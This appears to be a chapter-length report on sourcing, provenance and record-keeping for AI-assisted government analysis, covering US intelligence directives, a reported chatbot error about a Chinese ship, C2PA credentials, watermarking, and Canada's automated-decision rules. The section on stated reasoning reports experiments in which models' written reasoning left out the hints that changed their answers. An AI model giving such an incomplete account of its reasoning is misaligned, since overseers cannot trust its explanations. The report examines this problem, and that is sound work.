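American intelligence agencies have had common rules on sources and reasoning since 2007, long before their analysts could use language models. They adopted the rules after human analysts made a disastrous mistake about Iraq. The Aqua Book mostly covers how to check analysis, but these rules also specify what the finished text must show its readers.

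### The Iraq estimate and the reform law

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the American-led invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence.

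The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence was handling him, and American analysts could not question him. The estimate presented other sources as confirming his account, but one of them was a man whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator, though nobody had recalled his report. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story. Officials also removed phrases such as "we judge" from the public version of the estimate, so opinions read like facts.

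Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, though its provisions on analysis also responded to the Iraq estimate. The law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the agencies. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, it also required someone to ensure that finished intelligence is objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. ODNI turned these duties into two directives in 2007 and rewrote both in 2015.

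### What analysts must show their readers

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, contains nine standards of tradecraft, the working methods of the profession. One of them requires analysts to keep three kinds of statement apart:

- **Information** is what a source reported or a sensor recorded.
- **An assumption** is something the analyst supposes in order to frame or support an argument.
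- **A judgment** is a conclusion the analyst draws from the information and assumptions.

Analysts must state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in information. They should also explain what would change if it proved wrong. Other standards require them to assess plausible alternatives and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The endnote must identify who produced the source and give enough detail for a reader to retrieve it, including a page number if there is one. It should cite the most original source available, so analysts would normally have to cite an intercepted call itself rather than a model's summary of it.

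Analysts also describe the source's quality, including its access to the information, possible bias and age. For complex products, ODNI strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and whether they corroborate or contradict one another. An honest summary in 2002 would have shown how much the claim about mobile laboratories depended on Curveball.

Background reading goes in a separate, optional list, which analysts may not use merely to show how widely they searched. That rule would have excluded the reference list in South Africa's immigration white paper, if the text really never cited the works it listed.

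Agencies must keep a record of any source that might change or disappear, usually for at least a year. The rule's examples include web posts, phone calls and chat transcripts. When the rule was written in 2015, "chat transcripts" presumably meant chats between people, but the wording also seems to cover a chatbot session that an analyst cites as a source. It would not cover a session that shaped the argument but does not appear in the endnotes.

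Each agency evaluates its finished products against the standards in Directive 203, and ODNI runs its own reviews and reports the findings to Congress. Analysts can take concerns about bias or political pressure to an ombuds, an independent official who handles complaints. People affected by an assessment have no similar way to complain, although rules for automated decisions often provide one.

### Likelihood and confidence

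Likelihood is an event's estimated probability, and confidence is how well supported that estimate is. A gambler can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who gives a coup a 50% chance after reading one unverified report should have little confidence in that figure.

Directive 203 fixes the meaning of the words that analysts use for likelihood:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
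|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could take "high confidence that a coup is likely" to mean that a coup is almost certain.

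Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that a report of a grain shortage abroad is accurate. If it is, she puts the chance of an export ban at 85%, and if it isn't, at 30%. The overall likelihood is

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.685

or about 69%, which counts as "likely". But if someone discredits the report, her estimate drops to 30%, which counts as "unlikely". With several independent sources she might have reached the same 69% and barely changed it after losing one of them. The likelihood would be the same, but she could have more confidence in it.

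### Rewriting a machine-written sentence

Imagine that a model produces this sentence about Norland, an invented country:

> It is highly likely, with high confidence, that Norland will ban grain exports before the harvest, as officials have confirmed a severe shortage.

The sentence mixes likelihood with confidence, uses a term that isn't on the scale and cites nothing. "Officials have confirmed" also hides how many officials there were and how they knew. A version that follows the two directives might read:

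> An official in Norland's farm ministry reported in early May that state stores held less than two months' supply of grain.¹ The official had seen the ministry's inventory but is a rival of the minister and may want to embarrass him. Satellite images from 3 May show little activity at two of the five main stores, which is consistent with low stocks but does not measure them.² We assume that the government will protect domestic bread prices at the expense of export income, as it did in the last shortage. A ban on exports before the harvest is likely (55–80%). We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends heavily on one official. A large import contract would make a ban less likely.

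A current model with access to the agency's databases could find the two reports, write the endnotes, notice the forbidden mixture and suggest the assumption about bread prices. But it can't establish whether the official saw the inventory. The officer who handles the official has to find that out and record it. Directive 206 therefore requires analysts to take their descriptions of intelligence sources from the original reports and to explain any substantial change.

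If the original report does not mention the official's rivalry with the minister, a model might invent a plausible motive. An invented motive would be harder to catch than an invented book, because very few people may know who the official is. Someone also has to ask whether the satellite specialist had read the official's report before interpreting the images, because that would make the images weaker confirmation than they appear.

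### What the agencies have ordered and announced about AI

On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, ODNI issued Directive 505 on artificial intelligence. It later amended the directive to reflect his executive orders. Four provisions matter most for AI-written analysis:

- Staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions based on AI, and must be able to challenge or reject its findings.
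- Agencies must inform recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. They can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.
- Agencies must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable.
- Where relevant, AI systems must allow staff to follow Directives 203 and 206.

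The first provision allows an analyst to reject what a model wrote, but doesn't require a second person to check it. The directive also largely exempts free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public. An analyst who used such a tool to polish an unclassified paper might not have to label the result. According to congress.wiki, Congress has told the Director to apply AI policies to public models hosted on classified systems as far as possible.

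The basis for part of the directive is now uncertain. Its rules on assessing and managing risk draw on a 2024 presidential memorandum. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter in which three senators say the administration has revoked that memorandum. The agencies' policies are also under review for compliance with "Executive direction", according to an undated notice in ODNI's *Policies*.

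Federal News Network reports that a separate standard for open-source intelligence, which draws on public and commercially available information, covers how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. ODNI updated the standard in 2024, according to Pangea Research.

The CIA has publicly claimed the most ambitious use of AI in American intelligence analysis. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that on 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human was involved. That may be true of the writing, but it leaves open who chose the question and whether anyone reviewed the answer. Without knowing the report's subject or sources, outsiders can't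 judge how significant the achievement was.

Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments, which are an assessment's main conclusions, and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. He promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but this is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgments. Dooling's warning about skipping the writing applies here too. Comparing drafts with the standards is safer because an analyst can quickly confirm that a sentence mixes likelihood with confidence.

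An intelligence agency can adopt AI quickly for searching and translation while still requiring a person to open the sources behind a key judgment. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has defended moving quickly, saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). He is right that no such approach exists, and rival powers won't wait for one.

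### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, illustrates the danger of not opening those sources in time. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air.

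Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo after combining public information with classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

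The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. If the account is accurate, the second use of AI did as much harm as the first, because the document's format suggested that the claim had been through the usual process. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) points out that military officials are used to relying on documents in that format.

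Directive 206 might not have prevented this even if everyone had followed it. It covers only types of product that intelligence agencies have placed on an official list, and this report may not have been one of those types. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, analysts can also send out a listed product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. Commanders may have acted on the first version by then. The exception is understandable because a late warning can lead to deaths, but it allows incomplete sourcing when readers have little time to ask questions.

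An AI label could have prompted officials to look sooner, but an endnote citing the manifest would probably have helped more, because they could have checked the claim against it before anyone launched an aircraft.

Schuler relays CNN's finding that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. In their letter, the three senators asked inspectors general to investigate and wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", IANS reports. The agencies' experience with human errors shows that no standard can guarantee that. A more realistic demand would be that no military operation begins until a second person has opened the sources for the claim that justifies it.

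### Whether the standards improved analysis

No public study appears to compare the accuracy of American assessments before and after the standards. Individual cases prove little. The agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, but many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. The agencies' own evaluations measure how well products follow the standards, and a well-sourced assessment can still be wrong.

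Even measuring compliance is difficult. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 trained raters score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems against criteria based on Directive 203. Individual raters agreed poorly, but group averages were reliable. The researchers recommended at least three raters per product. Real assessments are harder to score than these exercises, so a single reviewer's approval is weak evidence of quality.

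Wintle and colleagues tested the likelihood scale on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). When participants saw only the words, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%. Offering the full table through a link, or the range in a pop-up, did not help much. A fixed vocabulary therefore does little for readers unless the numbers appear beside the words.

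### What civilian departments could adopt

Civilian departments could also separate evidence, assumptions and judgments with little extra work. In the speed-limit briefing, the fall in injuries in other cities is evidence. The claim that local drivers would respond in the same way is an assumption, and the expected fall in local injuries is a judgment. A model can label the sentences in a draft, and an official can correct the labels.

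The intelligence rules have no category for value judgments, such as how to weigh injuries against journey times, because analysts are supposed to inform policymakers without favouring a policy. Civil servants, who often have to recommend a policy, would need to mark these judgments separately so that the minister can disagree with them without disputing the evidence.

Review takes more time. If a department writes 1,000 submissions a year and three trained people each spend two hours scoring each submission in a 5% sample, that takes 50 × 3 × 2 = 300 hours, or about 40 working days. A large department could spare that time, but the review would find problems only after ministers had read the advice, so the department would still need the Aqua Book's assurer, who checks work before its release.

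Reviewers also need to feel safe criticising conclusions their superiors want. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching American intelligence staff to keep quiet. A department could copy every endnote rule and still get poor advice if its analysts had also learned to keep quiet.

Civilian departments can be more open about their sources than intelligence agencies can. Directive 206 requires agencies to remove sourcing information from products before releasing them to the public, so outsiders can't check the sources as Rudge did with Deloitte's report. Most evidence on road safety or teenage pregnancy is already public, and a department can publish its endnotes with the analysis. Where it has to withhold commercial data or legal advice, it could still describe what kind of source it used and how much the conclusion depends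 on that source.

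## Prompts, logs and provenance tags as a record of analysis

An endnote identifies the source of a claim but does not show the steps between the two. For example, a model may have summarised the source and an official may have reworded the summary. A department can record those steps in a structured log, in a signed tag attached to the finished file, or by keeping the chatbot's history. Public records law largely determines how long these records are kept and whether outsiders can see them.

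### Tracing one sentence

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted a general model for such records in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic concepts:

- An **entity** is a thing whose history someone wants to describe, such as a spreadsheet, a prompt or a sentence.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Running a model is an activity, and so is editing a draft.
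- An **agent** bears some responsibility for what happened. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

A few relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity uses one entity and generates another, the new entity may derive from the old one, and one agent can act on behalf of another.

Suppose a briefing states that "the programme cut waiting times by 12%". The source is a hospital table in which the average wait falls from 50 days to 44, and 6 ÷ 50 = 12%. A record of this invented example might look like this:

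| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export, 3 March | Appointment records | Table of average waits | Hospital data team |
| Model call, 4 March, 10:12 | The table, and a prompt asking for a one-sentence summary | "Average waits fell by 12% after the programme began" | Language model, on behalf of the analyst |
| Edit, 4 March, 15:40 | The model's sentence | "The programme cut waiting times by 12%" | Editor |
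| Approval, 5 March | Briefing containing the edited sentence | Approved briefing | Deputy director |

The model wrote that waits fell after the programme began, and the editor changed this to say that the programme caused the fall. Waits might have fallen anyway, perhaps because another clinic opened nearby. Someone with only the finished briefing would probably blame the model for the mistake. But the record doesn't show whether the editor had other evidence, unless the department adds a place for editors to give reasons.

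If the hospital later corrects its table, the department can also use the links to find every sentence that derives from it.

Under the W3C model, someone who delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome. That fits the Aqua Book's rule that an individual must be accountable for each role, although the W3C model also allows a record that names only the software.

Derivation is the hardest relation to establish. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. An analyst may give a model ten studies, and the model may take a figure from one of them or from none. The log will show all ten as inputs. Somebody has to open the right study and confirm the link, and W3C's provenance model doesn't specify how.

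### Content credentials

A log like this stays on the department's computers, while a reader outside government has only the published file. Content credentials put part of the record into the file itself. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and C2PA (2025) describes how the parts fit together:

1. The software that makes the file writes assertions about it, for example that someone created or edited it. It can include the prompt given to an AI system as an "input".
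2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. The reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted ones.

If the checks succeed, the reader knows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed and that the signature came from a key certified by a trusted issuer. A trusted timestamp can also show that the file existed by a certain date. The signature protects the assertions from undetected changes, but it doesn't show that they are true.

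The signature on a C2PA credential normally comes from software or a device, so it doesn't show that an official approved the analysis. The core standard doesn't identify the people involved, though C2PA points to extensions that can. A department that wanted the credential to include the deputy director's approval would have to add it.

A valid tag therefore shows how a file was made, not whether its claims are true. C2PA accepts this limit. The waiting-times briefing could carry a flawless credential that names the table, the prompt and the model, even if the hospital had counted some patients twice. A busy reader may take a "verified" badge to mean that someone has checked the facts. The unchecked claim about the Chinese ship gained unearned credibility in a similar way, because it was formatted as an intelligence report.

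The standard also works better for photographs and videos than for documents. The free toolkit described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats* can read credentials in PDFs but can't write them, so a department would need other software to sign its reports. If an official edits a signed draft in a program that doesn't support credentials, the hash in the credential no longer matches the file. Signing the file again produces a valid credential, but the list of edits will omit those changes, and the new signer implicitly vouches for them.

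Pasting a paragraph of the briefing into an email usually removes its credential, because the credential is stored in the file, outside the text. C2PA has tried to solve this by hiding credentials in the text itself. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that the method converts each byte of the credential into one of 256 invisible characters, which can survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley, who work on Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for those characters. C2PA intends the method only for cases where nothing else is feasible, according to the software documentation *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*.

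Even this method would do little to show where the sentence about waiting times came from. The invisible characters form a single block, so a person who copies one sentence will probably leave it out. If they do copy the block, the hash of the whole briefing won't match the one sentence.

A text watermark can survive copying because it is a statistical pattern in the words. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, so a count of 130 would be (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2 standard deviations above the expected count, which is strong evidence of a watermark. Nine favoured words in a 12-word sentence would be weak evidence, since chance alone produces nine or more about 7%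 of the time. Rewording the text also weakens the pattern. A watermark could help a department find undisclosed AI text in a long document, but it does not record the prompt, the sources or who approved the text.

### Prompts as public records

In January 2025 someone asked the British technology department, DSIT, for the entire ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. DSIT's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) shows that the department withheld it on 11 February. The Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) reports that it did so because the history would include personal conversations. The same day, the department received a narrower request for the prompts and responses from his work as minister, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) shows that it released them on 11 March.

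As technology secretary, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. Civil servants would normally cite sources when answering the question about small businesses. The prompts show what he wanted to know, but not whether the answers influenced any policy.

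The release didn't make ministers' prompts routinely available. In May 2025 the department refused a request for all ministers' chatbot records (DSIT, *FOI2025-00262*, 2025). Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) reports that departments had told *New Scientist* they kept no record of the prompts civil servants typed into Redbox, a government chatbot with thousands of users. The Freedom of Information Act covers only information that a public body holds, so people can't use it to obtain prompts that the body didn't keep.

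The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the Act, has since clarified the rules in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, announced in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026). Work prompts and outputs fall under the Act if the public body holds them. If the tool stores past chats, officials must search it for any that a request covers. They should also move official information from the tool into the body's own records system. Doing so would close part of the gap.

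Much larger disclosures came from cities in Washington State. Two public broadcasters asked nearly a dozen of them for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, concentrates on Everett and Bellingham, which responded fastest and most thoroughly. Staff had used ChatGPT for policy documents, grant applications, summaries of public comments and replies to residents. State guidance calls for labels on AI-generated documents, but none of the documents reviewed had one.

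The logs also recorded staff checking the output, which the finished documents could not have shown. When ChatGPT reported "significant concerns" about rapid development in 29 public comments, an Everett employee replied that the comments seemed to support more housing. Other staff caught invented airport statistics and a state law that doesn't exist. A good log can therefore protect officials by recording their checks, as well as expose carelessness.

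The collection had gaps, however. It included no chats from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, who had used ChatGPT and Claude for work. She told Sanford that she hadn't been logged in, so the chats weren't saved, and that the work was "transitory" anyway. Several logs end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export the history, which suggests that the cities relied on individual staff to retrieve their own records.

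### What national archives want agencies to keep

The most recent American guidance is *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sent to federal agencies on 21 August 2026, according to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Using a chatbot does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if someone saves it in an agency system and then circulates it or uses it for official purposes. Research that an employee never uses and audit trails that she keeps only to refresh her memory are probably not records.

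Agencies may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create another record, as soon as the later one exists. If the waiting-times briefing had come from an American agency, the prompt and the model's sentence could count as intermediary records. The analyst could then lawfully delete them once the briefing was finished, and nobody could see that the editor had introduced the causal claim. NARA's guidance doesn't cover the duty to preserve evidence for lawsuits, but that duty usually begins only when someone can foresee a lawsuit. The humanities grants case shows how valuable a prompt can become later.

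The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, updated in September 2026, treats everything an agency creates with AI as a government record. Agencies can delete most prompts and chat logs once staff no longer need them. They should keep outputs that contribute substantially to an important document or decision, along with any prompts that help explain how those outputs were produced. A briefing that a minister relies on would probably qualify. Staff who file AI text without reviewing it should mark it as AI-generated and unconfirmed.

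The Australian approach suits policy analysis better because it ties retention to the importance of the final document. NARA also considers whether officials relied on the material, but an agency that leaves its chats on a supplier's system can more easily argue that they were never records. Both approaches depend on the analyst recognising what matters before deleting the rest, possibly before anyone has questioned a claim in the analysis.

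### Whether an existing approval is enough

Oregon has tried to avoid extra paperwork by letting ordinary approval, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, serve in many cases as the record of human review. The state's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) defines human review as a responsible person confirming that the output is correct and suitable and being willing to stand behind it. Agencies add a separate review log only if they think it appropriate, though higher-risk uses need more detailed safeguards. For low-risk work, the reviewer scans the text and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, including names, amounts and citations.

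Neighbouring Washington has asked for more. The state's 2023 guidelines call for a disclosure that names the model, gives the exact prompt and identifies the human reviewer, according to *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025). MRSC, which advises the state's local governments, reports that Seattle approves only AI tools that can export all prompts and outputs.

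Oregon's approach has the practical advantage of not requiring a log entry for every use. If an official uses a chatbot 15 times a day and each entry takes two minutes, the log takes half an hour a day, and most entries will concern emails and formatting. People would soon fill it in without thinking. But an approval alone does not show whether anyone opened the sources, as with South Africa's draft AI policy.

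The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because software can save prompts automatically, while only a person can record what they checked. Seattle's rule takes staff almost no time once the city has bought a suitable tool, and Oregon objects mainly to the manual log. A department could save prompts automatically, use the existing approval for routine work, and ask for a written note only on claims that a recommendation depends on. For the waiting-times sentence, the note might read "checked against the hospital table; no comparison group". That would take less than a minute to write and alert the deputy director to the weak causal claim.

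### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out over many steps, such as searching, opening papers, running code and drafting. If an agent took 400 steps to write an evidence review and its log averaged 300 words a step, the log would run to 120,000 words and take about eight hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each step independently had a 0.2% chance of introducing an error, the review would have a 55% chance of containing at least one.

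Engineers have the same problem with automated laboratories. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the W3C provenance model to cover agents' prompts, responses, tools and model settings, and linked these to the surrounding data and tasks. Its example was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model would choose how to print each layer, based partly on its earlier choices. A bad choice can therefore affect later layers, and such workflows can run to thousands of rounds. With linked records, an engineer can trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, or trace forward to see what else the fault affected.

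Souza and colleagues also let users question the record in ordinary language, which is more practical than reading it, but their evaluation was preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and they did not test whether people found errors faster. If a language model answers questions about a log, its answers also need links to the entries they rely on.

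In an evidence review, a reviewer who doubts one sentence might have to follow only six of the agent's 400 steps. If the agent wrongly excluded a study, however, the reviewer has no sentence to start from, so they should also check the search terms and the steps where the agent rejected papers.

Even a linked log may lack the reasons for a choice. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) notes that a conventional record can show that one task used another's output without showing why the work took that path. It recommends recording each AI-influenced decision, along with its consequences and the rule behind it. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) notes that current logging standards cover the model's calls and actions but not the user's assessment of them. This omission probably matters more in government, where someone has to explain why the department accepted an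 answer.

### Whether a model's stated reasoning is reliable

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a department that files this text as the explanation can miss what changed the answer. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, an auditor would have read a plausible argument that omitted the hint that changed the answer.

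Later that year the evaluator METR tested hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, and the written reasoning almost always revealed them. Both experiments used models that are now old, but together they suggest that written reasoning is better evidence when the model needs it to solve the problem, as in a long calculation, than when the model is justifying a judgement it could have made without it. Deciding whether a study is "highly relevant" to a minister's question is closer to the second case.

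A department can get better evidence by changing the input and running the model again. If the analyst changes the later average wait from 44 days to 46, the model should report a fall of 8%. If it still reports 12%, the figure didn't come from the table. The analyst can also remove a study the model called decisive and see whether the conclusion changes. Because answers vary from run to run, each version needs several runs. This is too much work for every sentence, but reasonable for the few that a decision depends on.

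### Storage, privacy and avoidance

Storing text is cheap. If 10,000 officials each have 20 exchanges of 12 kilobytes a day, 220 days a year, a year's logs come to about 530 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Attachments and agents' logs would add much more, but sorting and searching the material costs more than storing it. The National Archives of Australia warns that keeping too much makes important records harder to find, slows freedom-of-information requests and leaves sensitive information exposed for longer.

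The Washington logs contained sensitive information. Records officers had to redact details of an open police investigation and computer code for tracking homeless encampments. In other logs, Sanford found personal information that the law did not allow the officers to redact. Staff had also asked about managing a colleague with ADHD and about applying for other jobs. A complete archive of prompts would keep all of this for years, and a hacker or a hostile manager might find it. The refusal of the first request for Kyle's history suggests that separate work accounts would help, but people will still type private things into a work tool.

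Staff may also respond to logging by using a different tool. An official who knows that the approved chatbot saves everything can use a free one on a personal phone instead, and the department loses the record and control of its data. The publicity about Kyle's prompts gave officials a reason to do this, because a sensible question, such as what a word means, can look foolish in a newspaper. Everett has told staff to use only Microsoft Copilot unless they get an exemption, while Bellingham lets them choose. Everett's rule makes records easier to collect if staff find Copilot good enough to keep using it.

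A department could make avoidance less tempting by deleting exploratory chats after, say, 90 days and keeping only the material behind finished papers. The Australian guidance would broadly allow this. Staff would need to know the rule before they start a chat, and the department would have to suspend deletion as soon as an information request, an inquiry or a lawsuit covered the chats.

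## Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies when software helps the federal government decide people's cases. Departments answer a scored questionnaire, and the score determines how much review, explanation and human involvement the software needs. This leaves less to individual judgement than the Australian guidance on AI records, which lets officials decide which prompts are worth keeping. Applying the directive to a policy briefing shows which of its duties make sense only when an official is deciding somebody's case.

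### Who and what the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency because of the agency's founding law. It also excludes national security systems, although the government asks departments to comply as far as they can without compromising security. The directive covers systems that a department built or bought after 1 April 2020 and older ones that it has significantly modified since, so an older system without significant changes can run for years without an assessment.

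The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (April 2023 text) defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, admitting someone to Canada, appointing a public servant and authorising a drug. The "client" can therefore be a company or a government employee as well as a member of the public.

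The directive applies to a system that gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even when the officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* explains that this is because such output can affect how an officer views a case. If a model summarises an applicant's file and leaves out a specialist's letter, the officer may refuse the claim without learning that the letter exists. An exemption for systems that only assist officials would also let a department avoid the rules by having someone click "approve" at the end.

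The directive exempts software that only does calculations or applies a clear legal rule, such as a form that rejects applicants under 18 when the regulations set that age limit. The exemption is sensible, but it depends on the department reading the law correctly. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, so its managers might well have claimed the exemption.

Most policy analysis falls outside the directive. The Government of Canada lists research, programme evaluation, brainstorming and drafting documents as out of scope because they don't affect anyone's legal rights. The directive covers a model that summarises the file of someone applying for a benefit, but not one that summarises 300 studies on whether to abolish that benefit. The scope guide still suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when a system supports policy decisions.

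### How the impact score works

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department has taken to reduce it. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data, and are worth up to 169 points. The mitigation questions cover topics such as consultation, data quality, privacy, audit trails and appeals, and are worth up to 77 points.

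A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which in practice means 62, may deduct 15% from its risk points. Its score is then

0.85 × risk points / 169

With fewer than 62 mitigation points, the score is the risk points divided by 169. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, 26–50% at Level II, 51–75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the final result. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

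The table lists the main duties as worded in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which contains the proposals that preceded the June 2025 amendments. The final wording may differ in places.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
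| Notice | Plain-language notice to clients | Same as Level I | Notice that also directs clients to an explanation of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service, or facing regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone, but staff can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
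| Training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2023 text was more lenient than the proposals at the lower levels. It required no notice at Level I and specified no approver for Levels I and II. But the proposals also dropped some duties, including releasing government-owned source code and planning for when a system becomes unavailable.

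Departments must document a system's decisions at every impact level. The Secretariat proposed that they also record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which an official overrides the system. A record of overrides would help departments detect automation bias. If officers received 10,000 recommendations and overrode none, either the tool was almost perfect or the officers had stopped checking. The department could find out which by planting errors in the recommendations and seeing whether officers caught them.

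### Scoring a screening tool and a briefing tool

Suppose a department builds a tool that reads applications for a disability benefit and rates each applicant as likely eligible, likely ineligible or unclear, and an officer then decides. Another tool reads studies and statistics and drafts a briefing for the minister on whether to tighten the benefit's rules. Both tools and their points are invented, but the maximum number of points for each area is real.

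| Area | Maximum | Screening tool | Briefing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| System | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 | 0 |
| Data | 55 | 32 | 6 |
| **Total** | **169** | **98** | **32** |
| **Score without deduction** | | **58% (Level III)** | **19% (Level I)** |

The screening tool scores high on data because it uses health records, and on impact because people who lose this income may fall into debt or become sicker. At Level III, an officer has to make every final decision.

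The tool stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd triggers the 15% deduction and lowers its score to 0.85 × 98 / 169 = 49%. That puts it at Level II, where software may decide alone. Removing the officer would change how the tool works, so the department would have to reassess it, but the tool might stay at Level II. The threshold gives a department a reason to add one more safeguard, but not necessarily one that addresses the tool's most serious risk.

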